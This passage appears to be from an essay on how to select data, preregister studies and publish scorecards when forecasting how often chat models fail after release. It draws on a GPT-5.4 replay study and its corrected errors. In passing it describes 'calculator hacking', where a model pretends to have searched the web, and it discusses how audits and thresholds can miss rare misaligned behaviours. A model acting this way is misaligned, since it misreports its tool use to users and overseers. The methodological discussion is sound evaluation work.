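The proposed remedy is to choose datasets much as medical reviewers choose trials. The researcher states which situations the results should cover, names a database likely to contain suitable datasets, and writes eligibility rules to ensure that the datasets are relevant and hold enough information to fit the simulation. The researcher also sets a minimum and a maximum number of datasets, widens the search if too few qualify, and draws at random if too many do. Other people must be able to obtain the data and repeat the selection.

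*Statistical parametric simulation studies based on real data* bases its simulations on real trials to compare four statistical tests for trials that rate patients on a seven-point scale. A search of the *New England Journal of Medicine* for 2017 to 2022 found 270 publications, and eleven selection rules reduced them to 15 trials. Differences between treatment groups were generally smaller in these trials than in four settings the researchers had made up beforehand. All four tests therefore looked more powerful in the made-up settings, and how far some tests fell behind the best one also changed. Part of the difference between the real trials and the made-up settings may exist because some of the real treatments had no effect, since the rules did not exclude such trials.

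Another example is a 2020 comparison of methods for finding genes whose activity differs between tumours and normal tissue, which took key settings from one kidney-cancer dataset. Applying eligibility rules to a public archive of 33 cancer types gave 14 usable datasets, including the kidney one. Gene activity varied unusually little in the kidney data, where median dispersion was 0.17, compared with a range of 0.16 to 0.45 across the datasets. Every method did worse as dispersion rose, so anyone relying on the kidney data would have overestimated all of them. The leading methods mostly stayed near the top, though, so the single dataset was a better guide to which method to use than to how well it would work. Relying on a single source is therefore riskier for a developer who needs to know a model's failure rate than for one who only needs to know which model is safer.

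Even when selection follows rules, someone has to choose the database and write those rules. Researchers often have to revise the rules when they meet cases they did not foresee, so the proposal requires them to report the final version in full. The database can also be slanted, for example because journals prefer to publish trials with large effects.

A safety team could treat each combination of product, region and month as a dataset. Three products, four regions and twelve months give 144 combinations. The team might keep those with at least 50,000 conversations, draw twelve at random, fit a generator to each and publish all twelve failure rates. The random draw would prevent the team from picking a month with few failures, but the team would still decide what counts as a product.

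### What OpenAI's team still decided

Williams and colleagues replayed real chats, so they had no generator to choose. They still had to decide which traffic to exclude, which weeks to use, which behaviours to track, how to instruct the grader, what to compare the forecasts with and how to score them.

They also excluded OpenAI employees and users who had not allowed the company to use their conversations to improve its models, in addition to business accounts, attachments and the other traffic already mentioned. They studied only the Thinking versions of each model. Most of these choices have good privacy or practical reasons, but exclusions can make the measured failure rate much lower than the overall rate. If a model fails 10 times per 100,000 responses on the 80% of traffic studied and 50 times per 100,000 on the 20% left out, the overall rate is 18 per 100,000. The study reports separate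 failure rates for OpenAI employees' coding tasks, but none for business accounts, Temporary Chats or conversations with attachments.

The prefixes for the GPT-5.4 forecasts date from 11 December 2025 to 31 January 2026, a period that includes the winter holidays. The team checked the forecasts against real traffic from 12 to 26 March, at least 40 days later. They skipped the first week after release, when many users were probably trying out the new model.

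The team took its categories for disallowed content from OpenAI's system cards, and slightly revised the categories from its earlier study for misaligned behaviour. The graders labelled only the last response in each conversation, using instructions OpenAI had already checked for its system cards.

The choice of baseline matters more. Replay's forecasts were more accurate than those from hard prompts, but not more accurate than assuming that nothing would change. A team that had registered only the hard-prompt comparison could therefore have reported an unqualified success.

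Which forecast does better can also depend on the choice of score. On the registered score, assuming no change did slightly better than replay. Replay wins 11 to 9 if we count the behaviours on which each forecast had the smaller multiplicative error. The ordinary average of those errors, calculated from the published rates, is about 2.6 for replay and 2.0 for assuming no change, mainly because replay's forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21. The geometric average, which gives less weight to a single large error, is about 1.75 for replay and 1.80 for assuming no change. All four comparisons use the same forecasts and outcomes, and a designer could defend any of them.

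### The registration and its revisions

The team limited this freedom by preregistering the study. Before seeing the results, it filed its forecasts and analysis plan on the Open Science Framework, a public website for such filings. The three hypotheses were that replay would forecast better than assuming no change, that it would forecast better than the hard prompts, and that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT above a stated rate.

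Williams and colleagues filed the first version on 6 March 2026 and say this was before GPT-5.4 was released. The other published dates suggest that the model was released on 5 March. OpenAI's system card for the model has that date, and the window for measuring outcomes, which was to open seven days after release, opened on 12 March. A difference in time zones might explain the discrepancy.

The team then made its replay software more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April. It did not change the behaviours, the measurement window, the hypotheses, the score or the statistical tests. According to the paper, nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April. This guards against deliberate fitting, but less well than filing before release would have. GPT-5.4 had been in use for more than six weeks by then, and people inside a company can learn how a model behaves from complaints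 or routine monitoring without opening the study's data.

After seeing the outcomes, the team found two errors in what it had registered. The hard-prompt forecasts contained a programming mistake, and correcting it improved them. The team had also miscopied one of GPT-5.2's real rates, entering 74 fabricated facts per 100,000 responses instead of 267.7. Both errors had favoured replay. The table gives the results at each stage. Its counts of behaviours come from another version of the paper by Williams and colleagues.

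| Analysis | Replay better than no change | p-value | Replay better than hard prompts | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 6 March | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.135 |
| Forecasts of 20 April | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| After both corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The p-values come from a sign-flip test. For each behaviour, the team subtracted the baseline's score from replay's. It then reversed the signs of these differences in every possible combination, 512 for nine behaviours, and counted the combinations whose average favoured replay at least as strongly as the actual average. There were three with the April inputs (p = 0.006) and 24 after the correction (p = 0.047).

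The copying error accounts for the whole change from 0.20 to 0.66. GPT-5.4's real rate for fabricated facts was 322.3, so the wrong figure made the no-change forecast look too low by a factor of more than four, when it was only 17% too low. Correcting the figure in the registered score moves the average difference by 0.00011, which is enough to turn a small lead for replay into a small deficit. One mistyped number could change the result because the score gives so much weight to common behaviours.

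Without a registration, the team could have published the April analysis, and readers could not have known that any other analysis existed. Someone less careful might never have found the errors, since people tend to check disappointing results harder than welcome ones. The registration gave readers fixed versions to compare, though it did not prevent the mistakes or stop the team from changing its software. The advantage over hard prompts appears at every stage, with varying strength, but the winner of the comparison with no change differs between versions.

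### The threshold for new failures

The third hypothesis was that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would reach a rate of about 0.003%. The team derived this figure from what its audit could be expected to find. It assumed that the audit would catch any new behaviour that occurred at least 10 times in the sample, and that there were at most 10 new behaviours to find. To keep the total chance of missing one below 5%, each may have at most a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than 10 times:

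$$\Pr\big[\mathrm{Binomial}(N,\theta)<10\big]\;\le\;\frac{0.05}{10}$$

With $N$ at about 700,000 conversations, the smallest rate $\theta$ that satisfies this condition is 2.86 per 100,000. A behaviour at that rate would occur about 20 times in the sample on average, so a count below 10 would be very unlikely.

As predicted, the audit of GPT-5.4's real traffic found no new behaviour, but this doesn't rule out failures that would matter at scale. A new failure just under the threshold, at about 2.9 per 100,000 responses, would happen about 28,600 times a day on a service with a billion daily responses. GPT-5.4's unsafe responses about self-harm were only slightly more common, at 3.7 per 100,000.

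The weak point is the assumption about what the audit catches. The threshold would rise to about 6.6 per 100,000 if the audit needed 30 occurrences to detect a behaviour, but only to 3.4 if we allowed for 100 new behaviours instead of 10. The evidence that the audit works is that it would have found calculator hacking, but that behaviour was fairly common. A team could test the audit further by planting ten examples each of 20 invented failures in the sample. Even if the audit found all 20, it could still plausibly miss up to 14% of such failures.

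Someone also has to decide which behaviors count as new. The team registered a rubric for this, but two people could apply it differently. For example, calculator hacking involves pretending to have searched the web, so a reviewer might have classified it as lying about tools and reported nothing new.

### A protocol for a generated test set

Suppose a developer wants to forecast how often a new chat model will produce harassment, using conversations from a generator fitted to the previous model's traffic. The protocol below combines practices from the studies above with a few additions, and has not been tested as a whole. The developer would register every step before running the new model on any generated input.

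| Step | Choice it removes | Choice it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the source data | Switching weeks or products after seeing a result | Which traffic to exclude |
| Fix the generator and its settings | Replacing a generator that gives an unwelcome rate | Which generator to name |
| Fix when tuning stops | Stopping when the measured rate looks good | What the stopping rule measures |
| Fix the grader | Redefining a failure after reading the responses | Where to draw the line between safe and unsafe |
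| Fix the score and the baselines | Reporting only the comparisons that went well | Which kinds of error count most |
| Report several generators | Hiding disagreement between them | Which generators to include |
| Hold out real data | Judging the fit on records used in training | How large a mismatch to accept |
| Score the forecasts after release | Dropping a forecast that turned out badly | What to do about a miss |

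The developer might use every eligible chat from the last four complete weeks as source data and publish the share of traffic that each exclusion removes. It would then divide the chats at random into one part for fitting the generator, one for tuning and one to hold out. Dividing by user is safer than dividing by conversation, because one person's chats resemble each other and could otherwise end up in both the fitting and held-out parts.

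The registration should name the generator's exact model, training method, instructions and settings, because settings such as a network's layer sizes or the rule for picking words can change the result considerably. The developer would stop tuning when the generator no longer gets better at predicting the tuning chats, since that measure does not involve the new model's failures.

Fitting several generators shows how much the measured failure rate depends on the choice of generator. Suppose ten generators give failure rates that average 10 per 100,000, with a standard deviation of 2. A developer who reported only the lowest rate would publish about 6.9 on average. If the developer publishes all ten, readers can see the spread, although generators built on similar models may share the same error. Some generators should come from a different developer than the model under test, so that they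 are less likely to avoid the topics that the model handles badly.

Before release, the developer can compare the generated conversations with the held-out real chats by running the previous model on both. The software and grader are the same, so any difference in failure rate beyond chance comes from the inputs. With 200,000 held-out chats and a real rate of 60 per 100,000, the developer would expect 120 failures, enough to measure the rate to within about 9%. At 5 per 100,000, it would expect 10 failures, and the uncertainty would be about 32%. The check therefore works for harassment but gives little information about much rarer failures.

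The baselines should include the previous model's rate and a replay of the same source chats. If the generated conversations can't beat the replay, the developer has little reason to use a generator for this purpose.

After release, the developer measures the real rate over a period set in advance and publishes it beside every forecast. In a forum post about their study, Williams and colleagues likewise argue that safety evaluations should be "forecasts with post-release scorecards". For this comparison, the developer has to keep a working copy of the old software and grader, since changes to OpenAI's replay software prevented a fair check of its forecasts for GPT-5.5. If the developer decides not to release a model, there is no scorecard, so the published record will lack the forecasts alarming enough to stop a release.

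Mistakes will still turn up, so the developer should log each correction with its date and report the results before and after it. OpenAI does something similar in the GPT-6 Astra system card. The card's change log records that, six days after publication, the company clarified which alignment tests it had built after training and expanded its account of their limitations.

A registered forecast also leaves open what the developer will do with it. In the GPT-5.4 system card, OpenAI wrote that it would have investigated further if it had seen more substantial deterioration in the most safety-relevant categories, but gave no figure for "substantial". A developer could register a threshold for further investigation along with the forecast.

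### Who can check the work

Using public documents, outsiders can read the GPT-5.4 study's registrations, compare the dates and recalculate the scores, which is enough to confirm the effect of the copying error. They have to rely on OpenAI to know whether the sample matched its description, whether the graders labelled it correctly and when someone first looked at the outcomes.

Deployment traffic also fails the proposal's requirement that other people be able to obtain the source data. However, *Statistical parametric simulation studies based on real data* accepts archives that give researchers controlled access, such as Vivli and the Yale Open Data Access Project, which share clinical trial data. Developers could let approved researchers rerun a registered analysis on a secure system without taking any conversations away, but the researchers would still see only the traffic that the developer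 had put there.

Two cheaper measures would limit what a developer could change unnoticed. The developer could publish a cryptographic hash of the source data, the generator and the grader's instructions when it registers the study. A hash is a short code computed from a file that changes if the file is altered, so an auditor could later confirm that the files were the originals. An outsider could also supply the random number used to select the sample, which would stop the developer from drawing several samples and keeping the best. Neither measure would reveal a misleading exclusion. The developer may also have to delete some conversations at users' request, and the hash of the full dataset would then no longer match.

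Goldfarb and colleagues go further and argue that companies cannot credibly evaluate their own products, just as they cannot audit their own accounts. Their employer, Forum AI, builds evaluations and so stands to gain from this argument, but the conflict of interest they describe is real. Under their solution, Forum AI publishes its grading standards but keeps its test prompts secret so that developers can't train for them. Readers then have to trust Forum AI's selection of prompts instead of the developer's.

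Using public conversations, such as those in WildChat, avoids the need for trust but makes forecasts less accurate. If an outside group published its random seed, anyone could draw the same sample and repeat the whole test on any model they can query. The group would still need the developer's real rates to check whether the forecast was right.
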